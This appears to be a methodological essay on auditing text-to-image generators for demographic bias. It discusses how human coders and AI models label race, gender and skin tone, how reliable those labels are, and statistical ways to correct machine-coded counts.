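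Knowing the circumstances of a death didn't seem to push labels toward a stereotype in the New Mexico records. Investigators were 24 percent less likely than relatives to describe people who had died from substance use as Hispanic, almost the same as the 22 percent for all deaths, even though drug deaths there disproportionately involve Hispanic men and a stereotype might have led investigators to record too many of the dead as Hispanic.

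Even so, hiding the prompt from coders takes little effort and is worth doing. An auditor can give the image files random names and mix all the occupations and generators together. Mixing also helps when coders gradually change their standards over a long project, since the change will then affect every occupation about equally.

Blind coding has drawbacks. In a picture of a nurse with a patient, a coder who hasn't seen the prompt may not know which person to label. Someone else can mark the right person beforehand, but this adds work. Coders also need the prompt to judge whether a picture matches it, so they have to do that in a separate round after they finish the demographic labels. A stethoscope or a hard hat can still reveal the occupation, so hiding the prompt works best on pictures that are also cropped.

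### Faces between two categories

In Freeman and colleagues' first experiment, students labelled the face halfway between White and Black as Black in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Psychologists call this pattern hypodescent, the tendency to assign people of mixed ancestry to the group with lower social status. It resembles the "one-drop rule" in the United States, which classified anyone with any Black ancestry as Black. But software set the halfway point, and that face may not look halfway to people.

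The tendency also depends on the answer options and the gender of the face. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Hypodescent Patterns* (Young, Sanchez and colleagues, 2021) combined 55 results from earlier research and found hypodescent when people had to choose between two races, and for male faces. When people had more options, or when the faces were female, they tended not to choose the lower-status group. Part of the difference between two options and several arises because anyone who chooses "multiracial" hasn't chosen "Black". The difference between male and female faces matters more for audits, because generators often produce mostly men for some occupations and mostly women for others. Coders could therefore assign race differently to equally ambiguous faces in images of mechanics and nurses.

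Some groups show the opposite tendency. Duke Today's *How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn’t Always So Black and White* (2023) describes a study in which Black children labelled multiracial faces White more often than Black. Biracial children did too, though less often, and parents tended to follow the same pattern as their children.

The tendency may not apply to other pairs of races, either. In *The Development of White-Asian Categorization*, participants rated faces on a scale from White to Asian, and their average rating was close to the middle. One explanation in the paper is that people may start with a bias and lose it as they adjust to a long series of varied faces. If so, a coder who labels thousands of images may be less biased by the end, which is another reason to shuffle the images.

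These results vary too much for an auditor to assume that coders overcount Black people and subtract a few points. It is better not to make coders choose a single race for every face. Freeman and Chwe describe an experiment in which people given a "multiracial" option chose it for ambiguous faces more often than "Black" or "White".

But people find the multiracial label harder to use. They take longer to choose it, and in a mouse-tracking experiment even those who chose "multiracial" moved the cursor toward a single race first. Hurried crowd workers may therefore choose it too rarely. A coder who chooses "multiracial" is also making a claim about ancestry, while "ambiguous" means only that the coder can't decide. Offering "ambiguous" lets auditors measure how often coders are unsure, but the more often coders use it, the fewer people auditors can compare with a census.

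Phạm's six-point scale avoids some of this loss. Coders still choose a race, but they also record whether they consider it definite, most likely or probable. The auditor can then calculate the results with and without the uncertain labels. Coding takes longer this way, and two coders who are equally sure of a label may rate it differently, one as "probable" and the other as "most likely".

### Who the coder is

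Seven of the eight coders in the orthodontic study identified as European American, and the eighth as both African American and European American. Even in this fairly uniform group, the share of patients whom a coder labelled European American ranged from 45 to 91 percent. Edgar and colleagues tested for differences between coders and reported none, but their test could not have detected any. It compared each coder's average share across the five races, which is always one fifth because each coder's shares add up to 100 percent. The coders also judged different sets of patients, so the range could reflect differences in the patients, in the coders' standards, or in both.

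People's experience with a racial group seems to affect which faces they place in it. In one experiment that Freeman and Chwe describe, White Americans were more likely than Chinese participants to label faces between White and Asian as Asian, and the difference was linked to how many Asian faces each group was used to seeing. In another, people in Hawaii, where many residents are multiracial, were more likely than people in California to label mixed-race faces multiracial.

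Countries also differ in how closely strangers' labels match people's own. Lu and colleagues cite a US health survey in which agreement was 98 percent for White respondents and 96 percent for Black respondents. In a project covering several Latin American countries, interviewers' labels matched respondents' own in only 61 percent of cases, and in a Brazilian survey, they matched in 75 percent. The surveys used different categories, which may explain part of the gap. But Sant'Anna and colleagues found that Brazilian employers also disagree with one another, recording different races for the same worker in about 20 percent of cases. They also found that employers in the north were much more likely than those in the south to classify workers with the same skin tone as non-White.

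PsyPost (2023) reports that a study of 271 Brazilians found no link between economic scarcity and whether they labelled mixed-race faces White or Black. About half of the participants had received emergency aid during the pandemic. Earlier research had linked scarcity to how people perceive race.

A more varied panel of coders better shows how different viewers see an image, but it will also tend to have a lower kappa. An auditor who treats every disagreement as carelessness may train the coders until they all apply one group's standards. Using a single majority label can also impose one group's standards if most of the panel comes from one background. The auditor can instead publish the results separately for each group of coders, provided that each group has several members. If the panel had only one Brazilian, nobody could tell whether that person's labels reflected a Brazilian way of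 seeing race or individual habits.

The right mix of coders depends on whose perceptions the audit describes. An audit of how Americans see a generator's pictures needs American coders of various backgrounds, and adding coders from five other countries would make it less accurate. A panel of American doctors is a poor choice for a claim about users worldwide.

### Hair, makeup and gender

Coders agree on gender far more often than on race, but they are still interpreting cues. Freeman and Chwe give the example of a man whose heavy jaw suggests a man and whose long eyelashes suggest a woman. Viewers settle on one answer within a fraction of a second. In most pictures, hair, clothing and makeup make that answer easier. If a generator nearly always gives women long hair and makeup, and men short hair and suits, coders will have little to disagree about. The near-perfect agreement on the gender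 of hospital executives may therefore reflect how conventionally the generators draw men and women as much as the coders' skill.

Cropping out hair and clothing would remove cues that ordinary viewers use, and coders would probably disagree more without becoming more accurate. Cropping makes sense only if the auditor wants to know whether the faces themselves differ.

Occupational clothing could also affect gender labels. A hard hat, for example, could make an androgynous face look more male. The experiments with suits and uniforms tested only race, so they don't show how large this effect would be. It should be small for most generated images, because few show people whose gender is ambiguous.

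Blind coding is especially important when prompts mention gender identity. Freeman and Chwe describe an experiment in which participants saw a dating profile with a photograph of a transgender person. Half of the profiles suggested that the person was transgender, and half gave neutral information. Participants then made a digital portrait of the person as accurately as they could. Those whose profiles suggested that the person was transgender made portraits that looked more like the sex the person had been assigned at birth. In an audit of images generated from the prompt "a transgender woman", coders who know the prompt may therefore see the faces as more masculine than other viewers would, and overestimate how much the generator misrepresents trans women.

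Coders who can't see the prompt still have trouble identifying non-binary people. Only some look androgynous, so coders will label many of them men or women. An "ambiguous" option lets an auditor count the faces whose gender coders can't determine, which is useful for showing how rarely a generator departs from conventional men and women. But that count also includes androgynous men and women and badly drawn faces, so it isn't an estimate of how many non-binary people a generator depicts, and it isn't comparable to the share of people who call themselves non-binary in a survey.

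## Is skin tone easier to code than race?

Some researchers code skin tone instead of race because it is visible in the picture. Coders don't have to guess where an invented person's ancestors came from, and they can code a face that looks partly Black and partly White without choosing between the two. Skin tone also matters in its own right because people often treat darker-skinned members of a racial group worse than lighter-skinned ones, which is called colourism.

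Skin tone isn't clearly easier to code than race. In *A Friendly Face*, coders agreed less when sorting skin into three shades than coders in most audits have agreed on race. On scales with more shades, coders often choose different ones, but usually neighbouring ones. Whether that counts as good agreement depends on which coefficient is used and on the range of people pictured.

### Three scales

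| Scale | Steps | Original purpose | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 6 | predicting how skin reacts to ultraviolet light | descriptions of burning and tanning |
| Massey–Martin | 11 | recording skin colour in a survey of US immigrants | an interviewer's rating from light to dark |
| Monk | 10 | representing skin tones across the Americas | ten colour samples |

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the first scale for patients receiving light therapy. Its Type I "burns easily, never tans", which coders cannsee in a portrait, so researchers often show them six colour samples instead. The scale began with four types, and Fitzpatrick later added two for people of Asian, Indian and African descent, which leaves few steps for darker skin. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in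 which the standard definitions fitted only 42 percent of an ethnically diverse group.

The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the ten-step scale, which Google released in 2022, to cover a broader range of skin tones. Ten steps is a compromise, because coders struggle to tell neighbouring shades apart on very fine scales, such as an older 36-shade chart.

### How well people agree

Much of the evidence on coding skin tone for AI research builds on two studies from 2023. Schumann and colleagues, a Google team that included Monk, used photographs of 19 people in good and bad lighting. Monk's label for each person served as the standard.

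Five photographers in India and five in the United States labelled well-lit pictures of 18 of these people, then poorly lit ones a week later. An earlier pilot had used dermatologists, who tended to judge the skin under people's clothes. The photographers' median label was within one step of Monk's for 89 percent of images in India and 83 percent in the United States. The photographers in India mostly put one person at steps 3 to 5, while those in the United States put the same person at 5 to 7. But only 3 of the 36 comparisons between the countries were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

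The team then hired trained crowd workers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, and five from each country coded each image. The median of all 25 labels was within one step of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. Labels differed between countries by more than chance would explain, although the reported test doesn't measure by how many steps. For pictures of varying quality, Schumann and colleagues recommend ten coders per image, two from each of five regions.

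Within each country, the intraclass correlation was between 0.86 and 0.94. This coefficient is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between the people pictured:

ICC = V(people) / [V(people) + V(coders)]

where V is a variance. Like kappa, it depends on who is in the pictures. Monk's labels for the 19 people run from 1 to 10 and have a variance of 7.9. If different coders' labels for the same person had a variance of 1, the coefficient would be 7.9 / 8.9, or 0.89. If the same coders labelled a generator's portraits, and the people in them had a variance of only 1, it would fall to 0.5. An auditor therefore can't assume that a coefficient from a deliberately varied set of people applies to a generator that makes nearly everyone light-skinned.

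*Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) also used a varied set, with 100 real people for each step of the Monk scale. Pairs of coders chose the same step for only 38.8 percent of the people, but were within one step for 88 percent. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.935. If each coder used the ten steps about equally often, an ordinary kappa for the same labels would be roughly (0.388 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.32. The high alpha means that coders can reliably tell light skin from dark, but with such a low kappa, a count of the people at one exact step, such as step 4, is unreliable.

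### Does seeing the face help?

*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that labelled skin tone. Only nine described their procedure in detail, analysed uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Four used racial terms, such as "Asian-skin", as skin tone labels.

They also ran an experiment with 165 coders in the United States, 78 percent of them White. Each coder labelled six images by marking the lightest and darkest tone that might fit, so the width of the range measured the coder's uncertainty. They varied the scale (Fitzpatrick or Monk), its direction, and whether the images were portraits or medical pictures of skin conditions with little or no face visible.

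Coders agreed more on the portraits. The choice of scale did not significantly affect agreement, but it did affect how wide the ranges were on portraits. Coders tended to give narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light. They also tended to choose tones slightly closer to their own, but this tendency was not significant and explained at most 10 percent of the variation. Few of the coders had dark skin, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of coders' own skin tone.

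Barrett and colleagues suggest that coders may have agreed more when they could see faces because they guessed the person's race and expected a skin tone to match. But the medical pictures also showed diseased skin, which may be harder to judge.

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) tested the influence of race more directly in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*. They used a colorimeter, a handheld sensor with its own light, to measure the skin of four Black and four White people. About 1,500 volunteers then rated photographs of these eight people taken with three cameras. The volunteers partly corrected for colour differences between the photographs, but their ratings also showed biases related to race. With only eight faces, it is hard to separate the effect of race from other differences between the people. Still, if coders use race as a cue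 to skin tone, they could agree closely while making the same error.

### Sixty volunteers and three AI models

*Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) used the same photographs as Schumann and colleagues to compare people's labels with those from vision-language models, which are AI models that take both images and text. It was a student workshop paper at EACL, a language-technology conference. Sixty volunteers recruited through posters at a Munich university each labelled 108 images. Three models from 2024 and 2025 labelled the full set three times.

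| | Average error in steps | Same step as Monk | Same third of the scale | Cohen's kappa for thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 35% | 81% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 27% | 79% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 19% | 71% | 0.57 |
| Best volunteer | 1.20 | 37% | 72% | 0.60 |
| Average volunteer | 1.46 | 26% | 59% | 0.34 |

The "thirds" are steps 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. GPT-4o mini gave a usable answer for only about three-quarters of the images, and the scores exclude the rest.

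GPT-5 mini was clearly more accurate than the average volunteer. The best volunteer matched Monk's exact label slightly more often than the model did, although Maurya and colleagues write that the model beat that volunteer on every measure. The volunteers were untrained and their labels were scored one at a time, whereas Schumann and colleagues trained their crowd workers and took the median of 25 labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 mini would beat a trained panel.

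Maurya and colleagues then used GPT-5 mini to label 2,515 generated portraits of people in 210 occupations. The prompts described each person as coming from a high-income or low-income family. GPT-5 mini placed 96 percent of the "high-income" people in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69 percent of the "low-income" people. The average difference between the two groups was about 1.5 steps for Gemini's images, 1.6 for GPT-5's and 0.8 for Grok's.

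Random labelling errors are unlikely to explain gaps of that size, because they would affect both groups alike. A bigger concern is that the "low-income" portraits may have had dimmer lighting or shabbier clothes, which could have led GPT-5 mini to label their skin as darker. The paper acknowledges that it tested the models only on photographs of real people, so their accuracy on generated faces is unknown.

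### Measuring colour from pixels

Software can also measure skin colour without anyone judging it. It finds the skin in the picture, averages the colour of those pixels and converts the result to CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally different. CIELAB describes a colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The simplest measure of skin tone is L*. Another common one, the individual typology angle, combines L* and b*:

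ITA = arctan[(L* − 50) / b*] × 180/π

A larger angle means lighter skin. Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an angle of 45 degrees. Reducing the light by a quarter would lower L* to about 58 and b* to about 14, which would reduce the angle to about 29 degrees, although the skin hasn't changed.

Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tried to correct for lighting in 3,200 images from two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each generator made 400 images for each of four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic". The software processed every image in five steps:

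1. It evened out the contrast in L* and blended the result equally with the original.
2. It treated the brightest background pixels as white and shifted the colours of the whole image to match.
3. It located the face and selected the skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips.
4. It sorted the skin pixels into four groups of similar colour and averaged the largest groups, until they covered at least 36 percent of the skin. This reduces the effect of glare and deep shadow.
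5. It chose the nearest reference colour on the Monk scale and two others. (The paper names two different formulas for "nearest", which could put a borderline face on different steps.)

The average Monk step was between 3.4 and 3.9 for GPT's four prompts and between 4.2 and 5.1 for Gemini's, where higher means darker.

This procedure gives the same result every time, but it may not be accurate. Balestrio reports that most of the corrected images looked more consistent on inspection, which is a weak test. He doesn't compare the measurements with coders' labels. Simpler methods have done badly on photographs. Matias and colleagues tested a colour-matching tool that chose the right Monk step for 12 percent of their images, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. Schumann and colleagues found that matching the average colour to the nearest Monk step gave inaccurate labels even when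 they cropped a patch of bare skin by hand.

### When the generator also chooses the lighting

Dark skin in bright light and lighter skin in dim light can produce the same pixels. With a photograph, a researcher could find out which it was by measuring the person's skin with a colorimeter. This isn't possible with a generated image, because neither the skin nor the lighting was real.

Any correction therefore depends on assumptions about the picture. If the brightest part of the background is a cream wall, treating it as white will make the skin look too blue. Asking every generator for a plain ID-style portrait reduces the problem, but the generator may still light some groups differently. Balestrio noticed flatter or cooler lighting on men and more blush and warm makeup on women, and suggests this partly explains why women's skin measured darker. The averages only partly fit that explanation,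 since the GPT prompt that produced the most women, "someone", also produced the lightest average skin of the four.

Makeup can also affect software and people in opposite ways. Blush can make software measure a face's skin as darker, while Cook and colleagues cite research in which redder lips made the skin look lighter to viewers.

The right correction depends on the claim. An auditor interested only in the colours on the screen can use the uncorrected pixels. Coders' labels are more relevant to a claim about the skin tone viewers perceive, because people partly allow for lighting. Publishing the measurements before and after correction would at least show whether a result depends on the correction.

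### Skin tone and race can give different results

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) measured skin tone and used an AI model to label race. People labelled Black had an average lightness (L*) of 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's images, 48.0 in Flux Schnell's and 50.1 in Imagen's. Audits that recorded only race could therefore count the same number of Black people in two generators' images and miss a lightness difference of nearly 19 points. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that lighting may explain some of that difference.

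Generators can also rank differently on skin tone than on race. Stable Diffusion had the darkest and most varied skin tones of the three, yet its racial mix was the furthest from US census figures. In Balestrio's study, software labelled about 96 percent of the people in Gemini's images and 97 percent of those in GPT's as White, but for the prompt "a person", Gemini's average skin tone was 1.6 steps darker than GPT's on the Monk scale.

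Skin tone can't stand in for race because racial groups overlap in skin tone. Someone at step 4 of the Monk scale could be White, Latino, East Asian or of mixed ancestry. A reliable measurement of skin tone could support a claim that a generator gives lighter skin to people from rich families, but it can't show that the generator underrepresents Latino doctors. Workforce surveys usually record race and not skin tone, so an auditor comparing generated images with real doctors still has to code race.

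## Do AI models code images more reliably than people?

Some audits cover too many images for a few people to code. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people in a collection of web images that developers use to train generators. A single coder who spent five seconds on each person would need more than 30 years, working without a break.

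AI models are more consistent than people in that a model usually gives the same label when it codes the same picture twice. They agree with human coders almost perfectly on gender. On race, the better models agree with a coder about as often as a second coder would, and they have the most trouble with the categories that coders find hard.

### Two ways to automate the coding

A face classifier is a model trained only to label faces, using photographs that people have already labelled. FairFace (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2021) is a common choice. After other software finds and crops the face, FairFace calculates a probability for each of seven races, and the most probable race becomes the label. If the software finds no face, the image is excluded, as happened with 155 of 2,500 photographs in a test by Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative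 Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*.

A classifier's categories are fixed. Onoda and colleagues had no Middle Eastern category, so they deleted FairFace's probability for it and rescaled the rest. A face to which FairFace gives a 50 percent probability of being Middle Eastern, 30 percent White and 20 percent Latino would then count as White.

The other approach is to show the picture to a vision-language model and ask for a label in words. The auditor can change the categories by editing the question. *BiasIG* (2026), a test of bias in image generators, uses these models rather than older FairFace classifiers because the classifiers often confuse the main person with people in the background. Many researchers also use CLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence. They compare each image with sentences such as "a photo of a Latino person" and use the best match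 as the label.

Both AI models and human coders depend on human perception. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that FairFace's labels record the race people perceived in its photographs, not how the people pictured identify.

To check a model, researchers have people code some of the same images. They need at least two coders, because a kappa of 0.7 between a model and one coder could mean that the model is poor or that the faces are ambiguous. Measuring how often the coders agree with each other helps to distinguish these explanations.

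### An audit of 45,000 ID photographs

Mucher and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, based their audit on proxies, which are facts that correlate with race without stating it. US courts have long accepted proxies as evidence of discrimination, for example when a lender refuses mortgages in certain neighbourhoods. The team chose 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames that were common among particular racial groups in census data. They turned these into prompts such as "A person with the last name Kim" and asked for a plain ID-style photograph. They ran each prompt 100 times on each of three generators (Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell), which produced 15,000 images per generator.

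The team then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, classify the apparent race of the person in each image as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. The model had to choose exactly one category and had no option for unclear cases.

The researchers compared the labels with the census using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If the census figures for three groups were 60, 20 and 20 percent and the images showed 80, 10 and 10, the distance would be (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20, meaning a fifth of the images would need a different label to match the census. The average distance was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion.

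Two members of the team also coded a random sample of 300 images. Cohen's kappa was 0.786 between the two coders and averaged 0.715 between each coder and Gemini. If chance agreement was about a third, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.06, so the difference could partly be due to sampling error.

Agreement on the Hispanic label was weaker than overall agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.463 across the two coders and Gemini. In 59 percent of the disagreements about that label, the alternative was White, and in 33 percent it was Asian. The two coders often disagreed about who looked Hispanic, and Gemini applied the label more often than either of them, including to people they saw as White.

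Imagen was the only generator that consistently showed more Hispanic people than the census for prompts about places, but this finding is weak because overcounting of Hispanic people by Gemini could produce the same result. The paper's finding that Stable Diffusion showed too few Hispanic people for all three kinds of proxy is stronger, because if Gemini overcounted them there too, the coders would have found even fewer. However, many of Stable Diffusion's people were labelled Asian, and the paper doesn't report whether Gemini or the coders chose Asian more often in the disputed cases. The comparison with self-reported census figures also tends, by itself, to make Hispanic people look underrepresented.

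The findings for other groups are affected less, or in a predictable direction. Imagen showed too many White people for occupations, and Gemini tended to label White-looking people Hispanic, which would make that excess look smaller than it was. All three generators showed too few Black people, and Gemini labelled only 172 of Imagen's images Black. This shortage is probably real, since at most 8 percent of the disagreements about the Hispanic label involved the Black label.

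Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that the Hispanic results are especially unreliable and that the overcounting also affects the distances from the census. If a generator shows too many White and too few Hispanic people, overcounting Hispanic people would make its images look closer to the census than they are. The team has published a tool, University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, that lets anyone run a 15,000-image audit of other generators. Its users should check the Hispanic labels by hand before relying on them.

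### Agreement with one coder

Gender is much easier for models to code, as it is for people. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) used an automated scorer to decide whether each of 965 generated images showed a man. One person coded 140 of the images and agreed with the scorer on 135, or 96 percent, with a kappa of 0.92. With a sample of that size, the true disagreement rate could be from about 1 to 8 percent.

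Even 8 percent is too small to explain the main result, that men made up 93 percent of the people in stereotypically male jobs and 22.5 percent in stereotypically female jobs. It matters more when comparing similar generators. Most of the disagreements were about hidden or ambiguous faces, where the coder guessed more often than the scorer. Since the scorer had only two answers, "man" and "not a man", people whose gender was unclear could be grouped with the women.

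The 96 percent that Contreras calls "accuracy" is agreement with one person, so any mistake that the coder and the scorer share counts as correct.

*EquiSteer* (2026), a paper on making image generators produce more varied people, shows how much the choice of coder can matter. Two human coders and GPT-4o, OpenAI's vision-language model, labelled race in 100 images from each of two generators, SDXL and SANA-1.5. The two coders agreed on 79 and 80 percent of the images. GPT-4o's labels matched the first coder's on 95 percent of both sets, but the second coder's on only 83 and 86 percent. If only the first coder had taken part, GPT-4o would have seemed nearly perfect. Its labels evidently divide races much as the first coder's do, but that doesn't show that the first coder's labels are correct.

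| Study | Attribute | Model | Agreement between coders | Agreement between model and coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mucher and colleagues | race | Gemini 2.5 Flash | κ = 0.786 | κ = 0.715 |
| Girrbach and colleagues | race | trained classifier | κ = 0.654 | κ = 0.638 |
| *EquiSteer* | race | GPT-4o | 79–80% | 83–95% |
| *EquiSteer* | race | CLIP | 79–80% | 48–55% |
| Contreras | gender | automated scorer | one coder only | 96% (κ = 0.92) |

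The table may overstate GPT-4o's reliability. Its agreement with the coders on SDXL's images was 95.1 and 82.7 percent, which can't be shares of exactly 100 images, so the researchers must have left some out. Both the coders and GPT-4o could mark a face "uncertain", and in a larger set GPT-4o did so for about a fifth of the images. If the missing images were the ones GPT-4o marked "uncertain", its agreement with the coders was measured on easier faces than the coders' agreement with each other.

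CLIP did far worse, and its errors changed the study's main result. It labelled as White only 26 percent of the people GPT-4o had labelled White in SDXL's images, and only 5 percent in SANA-1.5's, and it often labelled the others Latino or Asian. This made the original, mostly White images look more balanced than they were, so EquiSteer seemed to have less imbalance to remove. The method reduced SDXL's racial imbalance by 35 percent according to CLIP's labels, 65 percent according to GPT-4o's, and 67 percent according to the coders' labels on the small sample.

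Even with more coders, the problem remains if researchers publish only the coders' final labels. For *BiasIG*, ten trained coders checked one another's labels for 1,000 generated images. Five models matched those labels on race for 71 to 89 percent of the images, and one of them reached 98.6 percent after further training on FairFace photographs. The paper describes this as better than human consensus in ambiguous cases, but the coders' labels were the standard, so any departure from them would have counted as an error.

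### Do models and people confuse the same groups?

Girrbach and colleagues trained their classifier on labels from three vision-language models, keeping only the images on which all three agreed, so it learned mainly from clear cases. They compared it with two coders on 648 images. As the table shows, the classifier agreed with the coders almost as well as they agreed with each other.

Both the coders and the classifier also had trouble telling White, Latino and Middle Eastern people apart, and distinguishing East Asian from Southeast Asian people. The faces may be ambiguous, but models learn from labels and captions that people wrote, so they may also have picked up people's habits of classifying faces. Agreement between a model and a coder is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two coders from different backgrounds.

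Models can also disagree with one another on the groups that are hardest for people. Onoda and colleagues trained a generator to produce images of more varied people and measured the result with FairFace, CLIP and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. All three agreed on 53 to 80 percent of the images that FairFace labelled White, Black or Asian, but on only 14 to 26 percent of those it labelled Indian or Latino. In a separate test on real photographs, CLIP labelled 212 of 500 White people as Latino.

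The researchers scored racial balance from 0, when everyone has the same label, to 1, when all five groups are equally common. Before the training, the same images scored 0.29 with Qwen2.5-VL, 0.42 with CLIP and 0.49 with FairFace. Afterwards the scores were 0.64, 0.66 and 0.77. The improvement is probably real, since it appears with all three models and two of them played no part in the training. But the team left human coding for later work, so it is hard to know which score is closest to what viewers would see.

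They also found an improvement when they used only the images on which all three models agreed. That set leaves out most of the people FairFace labelled Indian or Latino, so it provides little evidence about whether the generator shows more of them.

### Judging stereotypes

Some audits use models to make a broader judgement than a race or gender label. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), twelve student volunteers rated 300 images from 0 to 5 for how strongly each showed a given stereotype. Two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, rated the same images. The models' ratings correlated at 0.76 and 0.78 with the volunteers' average rating, while the average correlation between pairs of volunteers was 0.65.

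This seems to show that the models did better than people, but the comparison is uneven. Averaging twelve ratings removes much of the individual variation, so anyone's ratings will correlate better with the average than with another person's. If pairs of coders have a correlation of *r*, one coder's expected correlation with the average of twelve others is

r × √[12 / (1 + 11r)]

With *r* = 0.65 this is 0.79, so overall the models did about as well as one more volunteer.

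| Type of stereotype | Images | Two coders | One coder and the average (estimated) | Qwen3-VL and the average | Gemma-4 and the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gender | 69 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| race (first source) | 63 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| profession | 84 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| age | 12 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| race (second source) | 18 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
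| religion | 18 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| socioeconomic status | 18 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

The two race rows use stereotypes from different collections. The models did as well as a person on gender, profession and the larger set of race stereotypes, but worse on religion. The figure for religion is imprecise because it is based on only 18 images.

Two models can also make the same mistake. One image showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies. The stereotype linked the trophies with men, so the image should have scored low. The coders gave it an average of 0.42, but both models gave it a 4.

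### Consistency is not validity

Dai and colleagues also tested how repeatable a model's labels are. A model labeled each image as showing the stereotype, its opposite or neither. Two installations of Qwen3-VL gave the same label for 96 percent of 450 images. But Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 agreed on only about 77 percent of images, mainly because GPT-5.4 labeled more of them "neither". For prompts that left the attribute open, Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52.5 percent of images and GPT-5.4 in 37.0 percent.

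One auditor could therefore run Qwen3-VL twice and report excellent reliability, and another could do the same with GPT-5.4, even though their results would differ by 15 points. Like having one person code the images twice, running a model twice can reveal inconsistent labeling, but it can't show whether other coders would apply the same standards.

A model can also get the direction of a difference right and its size wrong. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI photo editors lighten people's skin. On a scale where 3 meant no change, two vision-language models gave average scores of 3.46 to 3.64 for three editors. Human coders gave the same images average scores of 3.18 to 3.22, roughly a third as much lightening. The coders' scores also differed by race, in broadly the same direction as the models' scores. Seo and colleagues treat the models'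 scores as evidence about groups of images, not individual ones.

### Correcting a large machine-coded set

Auditors can combine a few human labels with many machine labels. They use a small human-coded sample to estimate a model's error and then correct the model's count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains this method, called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 generated portraits and picks 500 at random for people to code. In that sample, the model labels 75 portraits (15 percent) Hispanic and the coders label 50 (10 percent) Hispanic, so the model overcounts by 5 points. Among the other 9,500 portraits, the model labels 14 percent Hispanic. The corrected share is 14 − 5 = 9 percent.

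The general formula is

corrected share = λ × M + (H − λ × m)

where M is the model's share in the uncoded images, m is its share in the sample, and H is the coders' share in the sample. The number λ sets how much weight the model's labels get. With λ = 1 the formula gives the 9 percent above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model.

The best λ depends on how closely the model's labels match the coders'. If the model agreed with the coders on 45 of the 50 people they labelled Hispanic, the best λ is about 0.56 and the corrected Hispanic share is 9.4 percent, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 10 percent, with a margin of 2.6 points. Without the model, people would have to code about 940 images to be as precise as the corrected estimate.

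The correction works even if the model is badly biased, but a poor model adds little precision. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that the correction can be worse than using human labels alone. For normally distributed data, it helps only if the correlation between human and machine labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human-coded items. This threshold is 0.35 for 10 items but only 0.04 for 500. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs, and warns that treating a model's labels as real observations produces too many false positives.

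The human-coded images must be a random sample, or one in which the auditor knows each image's chance of selection. Each group in a comparison also needs its own sample, because a model may overcount Hispanic people in one generator's images but not in another's. Mucher's 300 images could help correct an overall total. But the audit had 450 combinations of generator and prompt, so each had less than one human-coded image on average. That is too few to correct the result for a single city or surname.

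### When the coders disagree

The correction moves the model's count toward what the coders would have found. If a different coder labelled 16 percent of the same 500 people Hispanic, the corrected share with λ = 1 would be 14 + (16 − 15) = 15 percent instead of 9. Both estimates would have margins of error below 4 points, so each would seem to rule out the other. These margins account for random variation in which images are sampled, but not for the choice of coder.

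*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026), a paper on coding texts, explains why this happens. The correction assumes that an expert can assign a text's true label by reading it. That assumption fails if the text doesn't contain the information the definition requires. Generated faces are an extreme case, since some codebooks define race by ancestry, which no expert can supply for a generated face.

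Some newer methods allow for mistakes in the human labels. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) describes one that uses several labels for each item. It is designed for random mistakes people make even when the rule is clear. It helps less when one coder consistently sees a group of faces as White and another consistently sees them as Latino.

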